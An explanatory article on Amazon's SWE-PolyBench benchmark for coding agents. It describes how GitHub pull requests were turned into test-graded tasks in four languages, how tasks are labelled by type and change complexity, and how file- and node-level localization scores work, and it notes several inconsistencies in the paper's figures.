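# SWE-PolyBench: Amazon's four-language coding-agent benchmark and its localization metrics

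## What is SWE-PolyBench, and which gaps was it built to fill?

SWE-PolyBench is a benchmark for coding agents, which are language models combined with programs that let them search, edit and run code in a software project. Rashid, Bock and colleagues at AWS AI Labs, a research group at Amazon's cloud-computing company, introduced it in April 2025 in the paper *SWE-PolyBench*. It contains 2,110 tasks in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python. Each task is based on a real bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub, and tests determine whether the agent's code resolves it. The researchers built the benchmark because they thought the field relied too heavily on one older benchmark, SWE-bench, which covers only Python.

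### From an issue to a graded patch

Programmers keep a project's code and the record of every change to it in a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a short post that describes the problem. A developer who wants to solve it submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. The changes are written as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add.

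OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a short example from SWE-bench, whose tasks work the same way as SWE-PolyBench's. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue contains the error message and a few lines of code that trigger the crash, which happened because the function used a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The pull request that closed the issue fixed the function and added a test that calls `kernS` on the same input and checks that it returns the right expression.

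To turn this into a task, a benchmark builder restores the repository to its state before the fix and splits the pull request in two. The code changes become the gold patch, or reference solution, and the test changes become the test patch, which is used for grading. The agent gets the old code and the issue text but sees neither patch. It has to find `kernS` in the library, work out why the variable has no value, and edit the code to produce its own patch.

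A program called the harness grades the agent's work. It sets up an environment in which the old version of the project still runs, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Fail-to-pass tests, such as the new SymPy test, fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, and they detect patches that fix one function but break another. To solve the task, the agent's patch must pass every test of both kinds, but it need not resemble the gold patch. The main score in this kind of benchmark is the pass rate, the share of tasks that an agent solves.

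A pass rate measures the whole agent, not just its base model, the language model inside it. The same model can get very different scores depending on the program around it. OpenAI cites GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained SWE-bench tasks. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of them in an early program that only retrieved relevant text for the model, and 28.3% in an agent called CodeR.

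### SWE-bench, the model for the design

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of turning GitHub's history into tasks. Earlier coding benchmarks, such as HumanEval, mostly consisted of self-contained puzzles with solutions of a few lines. Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks in which a model first has to navigate a large codebase. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and made tasks from the 2,294 that had been merged, resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and produced at least one fail-to-pass test.

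SWE-bench requires models to find the code that needs changing in a large repository. On average, a repository has about 3,000 non-test files containing 438,000 lines of code, while the gold patch touches 1.7 files and 33 lines. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a standard text-search method picked the files for it to read. About a year and a half later, Rashid and colleagues put the top pass rate at 33.83%, and the public leaderboard had more than 50 submissions.

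SWE-bench's automatic filters let through tasks that no agent could reasonably solve. OpenAI describes one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which the reported issue is that a function ignores its `copy` parameter. The fail-to-pass test passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. The agent never sees that discussion, so a sensible repair would fail.

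To remove such cases, OpenAI had 93 software developers review a random sample of 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. It discarded any task to which even one reviewer seriously objected. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions, and 68.3% were discarded overall. OpenAI acknowledges that this rule probably removed some sound tasks too. In August 2024 it published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's best pass rate with open-source agents rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on Verified. OpenAI attributes this largely to the removal of impossible tasks, since the pass rate also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Verified became the usual benchmark for coding agents, but OpenAI has since stopped using it, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench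 Verified* explains its reasons.

Amazon's researchers reused nearly all of the SWE-bench design. AWS's launch announcement, *Amazon introduces SWE-PolyBench, a multilingual benchmark for AI Coding Agents*, describes the work as an extension of the SWE-bench collection pipeline to three more languages. SWE-PolyBench uses the same two kinds of test and the same all-or-nothing grading. Its repositories are new, because the researchers excluded every project already in SWE-bench.

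### Four complaints about SWE-bench

Rashid and colleagues credit SWE-bench with setting the standard but list four faults in it. It contains only Python, most of its tasks are bug fixes, and one project, the web framework Django, supplies more than 45% of the tasks. The fourth fault is that agents tuned to a single dataset don't work well elsewhere. SWE-PolyBench corrects some of these faults much more fully than others.

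The researchers chose four of the ten most popular programming languages in a 2023 developer survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. VentureBeat's launch report, *Amazon's SWE-PolyBench just exposed the dirty secret about your AI coding assistant*, notes that large companies commonly work in several languages at once, so a Python score gives them little information about how an agent would perform on much of their code. However, the benchmark covers the four languages very unevenly.

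| Language | Tasks in the full set | Share of all tasks | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 165 | 7.8% | 6 |
| JavaScript | 1,017 | 48.2% | 4 |
| TypeScript | 729 | 34.5% | 5 |
| Python | 199 | 9.4% | 6 |
| Total | 2,110 | 100% | 21 |

JavaScript and TypeScript, two closely related languages that developers use above all for web software, make up 83% of the full set. An overall pass rate on it is therefore mostly a pass rate on those two. (One table in the paper's appendix gives 1,078 JavaScript tasks, but only 1,017 brings the total to 2,110.)

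Bug fixes do dominate the earlier benchmarks, making up 75.5% of SWE-bench and 87.2% of SWE-bench Verified, according to the SWE-PolyBench paper. They also make up 74.5% of the full SWE-PolyBench set, nearly the same share as in SWE-bench. PB500, a selection of 500 of its tasks, is more varied because the researchers deliberately included a larger share of feature requests and refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does).

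Django's share matters because an agent can do well on nearly half the tasks by being suited to one project's conventions and layout. The 45% figure probably describes the Verified subset, which the researchers single out in the same passage. SWE-PolyBench draws on 21 repositories, compared with 12 in SWE-bench, but four of them supply all of the JavaScript tasks, which make up nearly half of the benchmark. The concentration has therefore eased less than the number of repositories suggests.

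The last complaint, that agents are tuned to one dataset, is the least well supported. The researchers compare this tuning with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target, but they offer no experiment that isolates the effect. Their evidence is their experience of getting existing agents to run on the new tasks. Agentless, an open agent that had done well on SWE-bench, located faults with a parser that reads only Python. Another agent, Aider, ran a project's existing tests through pytest, a Python tool. The researchers had to replace or remove these parts before either agent could work on all four languages.

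Kabir Khandpur, who built a separate benchmark called SWE-bench Multilingual with the SWE-bench team, also concluded that agent programs often rely on Python-specific tools and so effectively overfit to SWE-bench Verified. This is good evidence that developers built their agents around a Python benchmark, but weaker evidence that the agents had lost any general ability, because a Python-only parser is an engineering choice that developers can undo, as Amazon's researchers then did.

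### What Amazon released, and when

Rashid and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper on 11 April 2025 and the third on 23 April. They released the full set of 2,110 tasks with the paper, along with PB500, a subset with 125 tasks per language, the harness, and a public leaderboard. PB500 is meant to reduce cost, since every task requires a long language model run followed by a test run, and a small team may want a result before paying to run the full set. The harness includes the files that rebuild each task's environment, so others can grade an agent under the same conditions.

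The earliest entries on Amazon Science's *SWE PolyBench* leaderboard date from 2 April 2025 and belong to the open agents that the researchers had adapted. Amazon's commercial coding agent, Amazon Q Developer Agent, followed on 11 April, the date of the paper's first version, so the company both runs the leaderboard and competes on it.

Nobody had checked the tasks by hand at that point, which the researchers listed as a limitation. In August 2025 Amazon followed SWE-bench's precedent and released PolyBench Verified, an annotated subset that now has 382 tasks, according to Amazon Science's *SWE-PolyBench_Verified*.

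The data's licence also became more permissive. An early description on the hosting site Hugging Face, Amazon Science's *SWE-PolyBench*, lists two datasets under a licence that forbids commercial use. A later one, Amazon Science's *SWE-PolyBench* card with all three datasets, carries the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, and this change matters to companies that sell coding agents.

### Other multilingual benchmarks

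AWS announced SWE-PolyBench as the first industry benchmark of agents' ability to navigate and understand complex codebases. That claim is loose, because the Chinese technology company ByteDance published *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) in the same month, with 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. A later version (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds Python, for a total of 2,132 tasks. Khandpur's SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine languages, none of them Python, but has only 300 tasks from 42 repositories because he wanted it to run quickly.

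SWE-PolyBench thus has the fewest languages of the three. It also began with less human checking than ByteDance's Multi-SWE-bench, for which 68 expert annotators reviewed 2,456 candidate tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a paper on collecting such tasks at much larger scale, similarly contrasts Multi-SWE-bench's expert annotation and manual verification with SWE-PolyBench's automated harness.

Amazon's benchmark differs from *Multi-SWE-bench* in scoring where an agent made its changes at a finer grain than the file. Both benchmarks sort issues by type and check whether the agent edited the right file. The SWE-PolyBench harness also parses the edited code into a concrete syntax tree, a full map of its modules, classes and functions, and compares where the agent made changes with where the gold patch did. In AWS's example, an agent that edits the function `my_func` when the repair belonged in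 `__init__` scores zero at this level, even if it had opened the right file.

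## How were GitHub issues turned into 2,110 tasks that tests can grade?

Rashid and colleagues reduced about 417,000 pull requests from 49 repositories to 2,110 tasks. They first filtered projects and pull requests by their descriptions and histories. They then rebuilt the old versions of the code, ran the tests, and dropped any pull request whose tests could not fairly grade a solution that differed from the original.

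### Selecting projects and pull requests

A repository had to contain working software rather than guides or tutorials, and its primary language had to be English so that the researchers could analyse code and discussions consistently. It also needed at least 100 pull requests, as a sign of established collaboration, an update within the past 12 months, and a permissive licence, which lets others reuse the code with few conditions. The researchers excluded SWE-bench's projects to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's answers during training. This offers limited protection because the remaining repositories are also public, and the researchers acknowledge that models may have trained on them.

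Many more than 49 projects on GitHub would meet these conditions. The smallest project on the list, a Java charting library called MPAndroidChart, has 378 pull requests, nearly four times the minimum. The researchers call the repositories popular but give no measure of popularity, so nobody could reconstruct the list from the published criteria alone. They also seem to have read the rule against tutorials narrowly, since the largest entry, with 36,730 pull requests, is freeCodeCamp, a website that teaches programming.

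The researchers took pull requests from these projects that solve an issue and include test code. The table below shows how many pull requests remained at each stage (from the paper's appendix) and the final task counts (from its abstract).

| Language | Repositories collected | Pull requests collected | Pull requests with tests | Final tasks | Final repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 17 | 69,374 | 1,433 | 165 | 6 |
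| JavaScript | 12 | 138,713 | 3,136 | 1,017 | 4 |
| Python | 10 | 57,327 | 1,012 | 199 | 6 |
| TypeScript | 10 | 151,836 | 3,042 | 729 | 5 |
| Total | 49 | 417,250 | 8,623 | 2,110 | 21 |

The "with tests" column includes only about 2% of the pull requests in each language. That share is so low that the column probably counts only pull requests that both include tests and solve an issue, despite its heading.

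The later stages affected the languages much less evenly. About 32% of the remaining JavaScript pull requests became tasks, compared with 24% for TypeScript, 20% for Python and 12% for Java. JavaScript and TypeScript made up 70% of the pull requests at the start and 83% of the tasks at the end. The benchmark's skew towards JavaScript and TypeScript therefore comes mostly from the choice of projects, and the test runs and final filter increased it. Rashid and colleagues don't explain why Java lost so many candidates or report how many pull requests were excluded for each reason, such as failed installations or missing fail-to-pass tests.

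SWE-bench kept a much larger share of its candidates, about 2.5% compared with 0.5% for SWE-PolyBench.

### Two inconsistencies in the counts

The main text of the paper gives a total of 377,300 pull requests, but the table gives 417,250. The higher number has better support, because the appendix's counts of pull requests collected from each of the 49 repositories add up to exactly that total. The main text also describes 377,300 as the number left after the researchers required an issue and tests, which cannot be right if only 8,623 pull requests had tests. The discrepancy doesn't change the final tasks, but the appendix total is the better one for calculating how selective the pipeline was.

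The appendix also gives the wrong number of JavaScript tasks, 1,078 instead of 1,017. The benchmark's total and the public leaderboard, which Rashid and colleagues released with the benchmark, both confirm the lower number. The leaderboard lists a JavaScript pass rate of 12.59% for Aider-PB, their four-language version of the open agent Aider, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Solving 128 of 1,017 tasks gives that percentage, but no whole number of tasks out of 1,078 does. The researchers don't explain the extra 61 tasks, which they may have removed late in the process.

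The paper also doesn't identify the 21 repositories that supplied the final tasks. The 49 candidates include Spring Boot and Netty in Java, React and Node.js in JavaScript, Visual Studio Code and Angular in TypeScript, and Transformers and Keras in Python, but these well-known projects may not have any tasks in the benchmark. AWS says only that the final selection ranges from web frameworks to code editors and machine-learning tools. Each task in the dataset includes its repository's name, so users can find the full list and count the tasks for each project from the data file.

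On average, each JavaScript repository supplies 254 tasks and each TypeScript repository 146, compared with 33 for Python and 28 for Java. Because each language has so few repositories, a score for one language also depends heavily on which repositories were included.

### Rebuilding the code and running the tests twice

An old version of a project usually runs only with suitable versions of its programming language, libraries and build tools. Rashid and colleagues therefore defined a Dockerfile for each task. A Dockerfile is a list of instructions for Docker, a program that runs software in isolated environments called containers. Docker follows the instructions to build an image, a stored copy of an operating system with the project and its libraries already installed. It can then start a fresh container from the image for each test run.

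The image contains the project at its base commit, the version onto which the maintainers merged the pull request. Neither the gold patch nor the test patch has been applied yet.

Much of this work was manual, because each language has its own package manager, installation steps and version requirements. Java projects commonly use Maven to fetch libraries and build the program, while JavaScript and TypeScript projects typically use npm. A project's requirements can also change from year to year. The researchers configured the Dockerfiles by hand for each repository, and sometimes for particular base commits. This manual setup limits how many projects a benchmark can cover.

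Once a project ran, the researchers executed its tests before and after applying the gold patch and recorded only the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. A test that fails both times, perhaps because it needs a network connection that the container lacks, doesn't affect grading.

Every task needs at least one fail-to-pass test. Without one, the old code would already satisfy all the tests, and an agent could solve the task without changing anything. This requirement removes pull requests whose new tests check something that already worked and those whose tests never ran successfully in the container.

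The results go into a data file with one row per task. According to the dataset description by Rashid and colleagues, each row contains the issue's title and text, the base commit, both patches, the names of the two groups of tests, the Dockerfile and the command that runs the tests. It also contains any comments posted on the issue before the pull request's first commit. The dataset stores these comments separately from the problem statement because they can reveal the cause of a bug, which developers often discuss before anyone fixes it.

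### Why some new code cannot be graded

The last filter removes pull requests that Rashid and colleagues call untestable, in which the gold patch creates a new file and the tests check its contents. A test has to refer to code by its location and name, and an agent can't know which location and name the original developer chose.

Suppose a user opens an issue asking a JavaScript project to display 90 seconds as "1 min 30 s". The developer writes a function called `formatDuration` in a new file, `duration.js`, and the new test imports it from there. An agent might write an equally good function but call it `readableTime` and put it in `time.js`. The test would then fail because `duration.js` doesn't exist. Counting this as a failure would penalise the agent for not guessing a file name, so the researchers drop such tasks.

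This makes the grading fairer but excludes a lot of ordinary programming work. Developers often put a new component, command or module in its own file and test it directly, and they do the same when they split a large file into smaller ones. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot test an agent on building a website from scratch or adding a completely new feature to an application. The 463 feature requests in the full set are therefore mostly requests to extend existing code, and a good score on them is little evidence that an agent can design a new part of a program.

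The filter applies only to new files, so it leaves some of the problem in place. A developer can also add a new function to an existing file, and a test that calls this function by name poses the same difficulty for an agent unless the issue mentions the name. Such tasks can stay in the benchmark, and they are part of the wider problem of tests that are too specific.

### How the pass rate works

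The grading rule has a short formal definition. Let *p* be the problem statement and *r* the repository before the fix. An agent *f* takes both and returns an edited repository, *f*(*p*, *r*). Each task has two functions that return 1 if every test in a group passes and 0 otherwise, one for the pass-to-pass tests (P2P) and one for the fail-to-pass tests (F2P). On the original repository they give

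$$t_{P2P}(r) = 1, \qquad t_{F2P}(r) = 0.$$

The result for the task, *t*, is 1 only if both functions return 1:

$$t = t_{P2P} \wedge t_{F2P}.$$

The pass rate on a dataset *D* is the average of these results over all its tasks:

$$\text{PassRate}(f, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,r,t) \in D} t(f(p,r)).$$

An invented example shows how strict the rule is. A library's `slugify` function turns titles into text for web addresses. It lowercases the title, replaces spaces with hyphens and deletes every character that isn't a plain letter, a digit or a hyphen. A user complains that "Crème brûlée" becomes `crme-brle`. The gold patch adds a step that converts accented letters into plain ones before the deletion. The agent adds the same conversion, but it also removes the deletion step because it decides that step caused the bug.

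| Test | Old code | With the gold patch | With the agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crème brûlée" becomes `creme-brulee` (fail-to-pass) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| "Hello World" becomes `hello-world` (pass-to-pass) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "What's new?" becomes `whats-new` (pass-to-pass) | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The agent has fixed the reported bug, so the fail-to-pass function returns 1. But its patch now leaves the apostrophe and question mark in "What's new?", so the pass-to-pass test for that string fails. The pass-to-pass function returns 0, and the whole task scores 0, the same as an empty patch. If none of the project's tests had included punctuation, the patch would have counted as a full solution.

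The formula weights every task equally, so languages with more tasks count for more in the overall score. The leaderboard pass rates for Aider-PB with Claude 3.5 Sonnet correspond to 26 solved tasks in Java, 48 in Python, 128 in JavaScript and 95 in TypeScript, for a total of 297 out of 2,110, or 14.1%. A simple average of the four language scores would be higher, at 16.4%, because the agent did best in Python, which has few tasks.

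Rashid and colleagues attach a standard error to each pass rate. They estimated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results (2,000 here) and measuring how much the average varies between them. The published values are close to those from the usual formula for a proportion,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

where *q* is the pass rate and *n* the number of tasks. For Aider-PB this gives about 1.0 percentage point on the 1,017 JavaScript tasks but 2.8 on the 165 Java tasks. The error therefore reflects how much a score depends on the particular tasks in the set. It doesn't appear to include the variation from running the same agent again, which can also change the result. The formula treats an agent as if it always gave the same answer, and the researchers note that real agents usually don't.

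### Storage, run time and licence

The data file is about 100 MB, but the images built from it are far larger. According to a mirrored copy of the harness's README, they take up to 5 TB for the full set and 1.2 TB for PB500, or about 2.4 GB per task in both cases, so even the smaller set would fill many laptops' drives.

Docker builds each image in layers and can store a layer once when several images use it, so a benchmark's images can take up much less space if they share layers efficiently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reorganised the layers for SWE-bench and reduced 2,290 images to 67 GiB, a tenth of their earlier size and about 30 MB per task. Even before this work, the SWE-bench images took up much less space than the maximum for SWE-PolyBench. Larger projects may explain part of the difference, since the TypeScript repositories that Amazon's researchers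 collected have 8,946 files on average, compared with 1,928 for the Python ones.

Epoch AI also published its prebuilt images for download. With them, it could run all of SWE-bench Verified in 62 minutes on one machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The full SWE-PolyBench set has about four times as many tasks, so a run on similar hardware would probably take several hours, not counting the time the agent needs to write its patches. Prebuilt images save the time needed to build from Dockerfiles and avoid builds that can fail because an old library is no longer available.

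The images can also cause trouble for agents. SWE-agent, one of the open agents in Amazon's experiments, needs Python 3.11 and other software in the container because it works there. Rashid and colleagues could not install this software in the images for 129 tasks, partly because some of those images had system libraries that were too old. They ran the agent on these tasks in a general-purpose JavaScript image instead and obtained patches for 111 of them. They counted the other 18 as empty patches, which lowers the agent's pass rate by less than one percentage point.

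The dataset's licence changed from non-commercial to MIT, but the tasks probably didn't change. The data file that Rashid and colleagues offered under the MIT licence on Hugging Face in autumn 2025 was about four months older than the latest update to its description. The earlier ban on commercial use was Amazon's own choice, since the researchers had selected only projects whose licences allow broad reuse.

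## How are the tasks sorted by type and by complexity of the change?

Users of SWE-PolyBench can break down an agent's results by task type and by how much code the gold patch changes. Rashid and colleagues used a language model to assign the task types and computed the complexity of each change from its syntax tree. They also had a model rate how helpful each issue is to someone trying to solve it.

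### Task types

For each task, the researchers gave a language model the issue text and the gold patch and asked it to choose exactly one of five classes. They don't name the model. Their prompt defines the classes roughly as follows:

- **Bug fix:** the issue asks developers to correct a reported fault.
- **Feature:** the issue asks for something new or for an enhancement.
- **Refactoring:** the issue suggests restructuring existing code, for example to make it more readable or faster.
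- **Testing:** the issue is about adding tests or reworking existing ones.
- **Security:** the issue asks developers to deal with a vulnerability.

The prompt lists five classes, but its last line allows only "Bug Fix", "Feature" or "Refactoring" as an answer. A model that followed this line would have to label a security fix as a bug fix. This may help explain why only 13 of the 2,110 tasks fall outside these three classes. Testing tasks would be rare anyway, because a pull request that changes only tests provides no gold patch for an agent to match.

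| Dataset | Bug fix | Feature request | Refactoring | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 75.5% | 18.4% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.2% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| SWE-PolyBench, full set | 74.5% (1,572) | 21.9% (463) | 2.9% (62) | 0.6% (13) |

AWS describes this mix as more diverse than that of the older benchmarks. That is fair compared with SWE-bench Verified, since feature requests are about two and a half times as common in SWE-PolyBench. The difference from the original SWE-bench is slight. SWE-PolyBench has a few more feature requests and about half as many refactoring tasks (62 compared with roughly 118). With only 62 refactoring tasks, solving one more raises an agent's pass rate in that category by 1.6 percentage points.

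The benchmark's selection method probably keeps refactoring tasks rare, because every task needs a fail-to-pass test. A pure refactoring does not change the program's behaviour, so an ordinary test of that behaviour gives the same result before and after. The 62 refactoring tasks must therefore change something a test can detect, such as a function's name or the form of its output. They are probably not typical of developers' clean-up work.

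Giving each task only one label also hides overlaps between types. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large refactoring tasks in several languages, has a model assign every label that applies from a list of ten. The model marked 66.5% of the tasks as refactoring clean-up, 43.5% as new features and 41.2% as bug fixes, so many tasks belong to more than one type. Overlaps are probably greater there than in SWE-PolyBench because ProMax deliberately collects large restructurings, but SWE-PolyBench has borderline cases too. If a user complains that exported dates ignore the local time zone, and the developer responds by adding a time-zone setting, the task is both a bug fix and a feature request. The model that labelled SWE-PolyBench's tasks had to choose one type, and it had seen both the user's complaint and the developer's solution.

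### How much the issue gives away

The issues range from full diagnoses to bare reports that something is broken. Rashid and colleagues therefore asked a model three further questions about each issue, again showing it the gold patch but not the rest of the code.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How well does the issue describe the problem? | Enough information in plain language; a reproducible example of the failure; a partly reproducible example; not enough information |
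| How much of the solution does it contain? | None; some steps; all the steps; the exact patch; a misleading solution |
| How precisely does it name the code to change? | Exact location in plain language; exact location in a stack trace; only keywords to search for; no location |

A stack trace is the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes, usually with file names and line numbers. The SymPy issue about `kernS` would probably count as having a reproducible example, an exact location and no solution, because it includes code that triggers the crash and names the function responsible.

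The questions come from *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on one of the agents that Amazon adapted. Xia and colleagues answered them by hand for the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3% of the issues contained the exact gold patch, 5.0% suggested a misleading solution and 10.0% lacked critical information. An agent can solve a task by copying if the issue contains the patch, and may fail because an issue is misleading or incomplete, so they built a smaller set that excludes all three kinds of task.

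Amazon's researchers thought that labelling 2,110 issues by hand would take too much work. They used the labels only to describe the benchmark, not to remove tasks. According to their charts, most issues either describe the problem well enough in plain language or include a reproducible example. Most contain no solution or only part of one, and most give the exact location in words or supply useful keywords. The four languages look similar in these respects. The researchers don't publish exact counts, so readers can't tell whether the share of issues that give away the solution is higher or lower than the 4.3% in SWE-bench Lite.

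The question about description was hard because the model had to judge whether a software engineer could solve the issue after inspecting the code, but the model couldn't inspect the code itself. The possible answers also overlap, since an issue can both explain a problem fully and include an example. The researchers advise caution with all their model-generated labels.

Users can't easily filter tasks by these ratings. The dataset description by Rashid and colleagues lists columns for task type and the complexity of the change but none for informativeness. To exclude issues that contain the answer, users would have to rerun the published prompt, perhaps with a different model and different results.

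### From a patch to a complexity label

The complexity labels need no judgement from a model. They depend only on where the gold patch changes the code, and the researchers find them in four steps:

1. They parse each changed file into a concrete syntax tree. The whole file, or module, is the root, and its classes and functions are nodes below it. A class groups related data and functions, and a function inside a class is called a method.
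2. For each edit, they find the deepest changed node, the smallest part of the tree that contains it.
3. They keep only classes and functions and ignore edits whose deepest node is the module itself.
4. They count the remaining nodes and assign one of four categories: None, Function only, Class only or Mixed.

The second step has a formal definition. Let *c* be the range of lines that an edit covers, *V* the set of nodes in the tree, and σ(*v*) the range of lines that node *v* spans. An edit affects every node with which it shares at least one line:

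$$\text{affected}(c) = \{v \in V : c \cap \sigma(v) \neq \emptyset\}.$$

The deepest changed node is the affected node whose lines don't enclose those of any other affected node. In symbols, it is a node *v* in affected(*c*) for which

$$\nexists\, u \in \text{affected}(c) : \sigma(u) \subset \sigma(v).$$

This prevents double counting, since an edit to a method would otherwise also count as an edit to the class and file that contain it.

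Here is an invented patch that switches a Python timer from seconds to milliseconds:

```diff
-DEFAULT_LIMIT = 30
+DEFAULT_LIMIT = 30000

 class Timer:
-    unit = "s"
+    unit = "ms"

     def __init__(self, limit=DEFAULT_LIMIT):
         self.limit = limit

     def remaining(self, elapsed):
-        return self.limit - elapsed
+        return self.limit - elapsed * 1000
```

In the new version of the file, the module spans lines 1 to 10, the class `Timer` lines 3 to 10, and the method `remaining` lines 9 and 10.

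| Edit | Affected nodes | Deepest changed node | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DEFAULT_LIMIT`, line 1 | Module | Module | Nothing |
| `unit`, line 4 | Module, `Timer` | `Timer` | One class |
| `return`, line 10 | Module, `Timer`, `remaining` | `remaining` | One function |

The patch changes one class and one function, so its category is Mixed and its node count is 2. If it contained only the last edit, it would be Function only, and if it contained only the middle edit, it would be Class only. With only the first edit it would be None, even though that edit changes how the program runs. None also includes patches to configuration files, which usually have no classes or functions. Two further labels, Single function and Single class, mark tasks that change only one node of that type.

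AWS counts a change to a constructor, the function that runs when a program creates an object from a class, as a change to the class. In Python, the constructor is called `__init__`. AWS gives an example in which it makes the same one-line change in two classes. In class A the line is in `__init__`, so AWS counts it as a class change. In class B it is in an ordinary method, and AWS counts it as a function change because it doesn't affect how the program constructs the class.

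The formal definition in the paper has no such exception. If the timer patch changed only the line `self.limit = limit`, the deepest changed node under that definition would be the function `__init__`, and the task would be Function only. Under AWS's version, the node would be the class `Timer`, and the task would be Class only. Rashid and colleagues don't explain the difference or say which version produced the published labels. A user could check by looking up the stored number of class changes for a task whose gold patch edits only a constructor. The difference could affect many Mixed tasks, since developers often change a constructor and a method together.

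### Complexity in the full set

The table below shows the average number of files and nodes (classes and functions) changed per task, and the share of tasks in each category. The SWE-bench figures are also from Rashid and colleagues.

| Dataset | Files | Nodes | None | Function only | Class only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.6 | 3.54 | 1.5% | 67.3% | 3.3% | 28.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.2 | 2.18 | 1.8% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 16.4% |
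| SWE-PolyBench, full set | 2.6 | 3.28 | 12.5% | 67.8% | 1.4% | 18.3% |
| Java | 3.6 | 9.81 | 0.0% | 32.1% | 1.8% | 66.1% |
| Python | 2.0 | 5.76 | 1.0% | 55.8% | 5.5% | 37.7% |
| JavaScript | 2.2 | 2.60 | 3.7% | 84.3% | 0.3% | 11.7% |
| TypeScript | 3.1 | 2.06 | 30.6% | 56.2% | 1.8% | 11.4% |

Java tasks have the most extensive changes on both measures. The average Java patch edits nearly ten classes and functions, and two-thirds of Java patches change both classes and functions. TypeScript has the lowest node count and the most tasks in the None category, about 223 of the benchmark's 263.

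These averages are higher than what a typical task requires. Just over half of the tasks, 1,085 of 2,110, change a single file, and another 417 change two. Only 278 tasks change five or more files, but the overall average implies that they change about nine files each and account for nearly half of all changed files in the benchmark. Node counts follow a similar pattern. 263 tasks change no class or function, 848 change a single function and 25 change a single class. If the single-function tasks change no classes, as the label suggests, more than half of the benchmark's tasks change at most one node.

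### Are the tasks more complex than SWE-bench's?

AWS claims that SWE-PolyBench tasks are more complex and closer to real projects than SWE-bench tasks because they require agents to change more files and more nodes on average. The claim about files is correct. SWE-PolyBench tasks require changes to 63% more files on average, and the average for each of the four languages is higher than the SWE-bench average.

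The claim about nodes is wrong for the full set, where the average task changes 3.28 nodes, about 7% fewer than SWE-bench's 3.54. The full set's share of Mixed tasks is also about ten percentage points lower than SWE-bench's. The claim holds for PB500, the smaller subset, which gives Java and Python much more weight. Rashid and colleagues use the Python and Java figures to describe the benchmark as structurally complex. They acknowledge that JavaScript and TypeScript have "simpler profiles", but those two languages supply most of the tasks, and the average TypeScript task changes fewer nodes than even the average task in SWE-bench Verified.

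SWE-bench contains only Python, so the cleanest comparison is between the two benchmarks' Python tasks. SWE-PolyBench's Python tasks change 5.76 nodes on average, 63% more than SWE-bench's, and a larger share of them are Mixed. This is good evidence that the new Python tasks involve larger changes, although there are only 199 of them, from six repositories. The researchers don't report medians, so a few very large patches could explain much of the gap.

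The number of changed files can be a misleading measure of complexity, as in TypeScript, where the average patch changes 3.1 files but only 2.06 classes and functions. Even if each changed class or function were in a different file, about a third of the changed files would contain none. Some of these may be configuration files, and others may contain type definitions, which describe what kind of data a program expects. Editing them can be essential to a solution but often takes less work than changing the logic of several functions. The large None category only partly explains TypeScript's low node count, because without those tasks the average would still be only about 3.0, below SWE-bench's.

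Node counts have their own bias, because languages organise code differently. Suppose a developer adds a constant and uses it in one function. In Java the constant normally has to go inside a class, so the patch changes both a class and a function and counts as Mixed. In JavaScript the constant would usually go at the top of the file, outside any class, so the patch would count as Function only. Some of Java's 66% Mixed share probably reflects the rules of the language. This can't explain the whole difference, because Java patches also change three times as many functions as JavaScript patches (7.35 compared with 2.45).

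Both measures describe the size and spread of one developer's solution, which is only loosely related to how hard the problem is. Renaming a function may require small edits in 20 places that an agent can find with a text search, while a one-line fix for a timing bug may take hours of investigation. Developers also sometimes include unrelated cleanup in a pull request, which increases the counts without making the issue harder to solve. In Amazon's experiments, all three open agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a larger share of the Java tasks than of the TypeScript tasks, although the average Java patch changes almost five times as many nodes.

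## How do the file-level and node-level localization scores work?

Rashid and colleagues also use the syntax trees behind the complexity labels to compare where an agent changed the code with where the developer did. They wanted this comparison because a pass rate doesn't show how an agent failed.

Suppose two agents attempt the SymPy issue about `kernS`. The first edits `kernS` but gives the missing variable a value in only one of two branches, so the new test still crashes. The second edits the code that prints expressions, which is in a different file. Both score 0 because neither fixes the issue. However, the first agent found the fault but repaired it badly, while the second edited the wrong part of the library, so their developers would want to improve different things.

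### Recall and precision for files

The localization scores are recall and precision, two measures that researchers have long used to evaluate search engines. A search engine's recall is the share of all relevant documents that it finds, and its precision is the share of its results that are relevant. SWE-PolyBench treats the places that the gold patch changes as the relevant documents and the places that the agent changes as the results.

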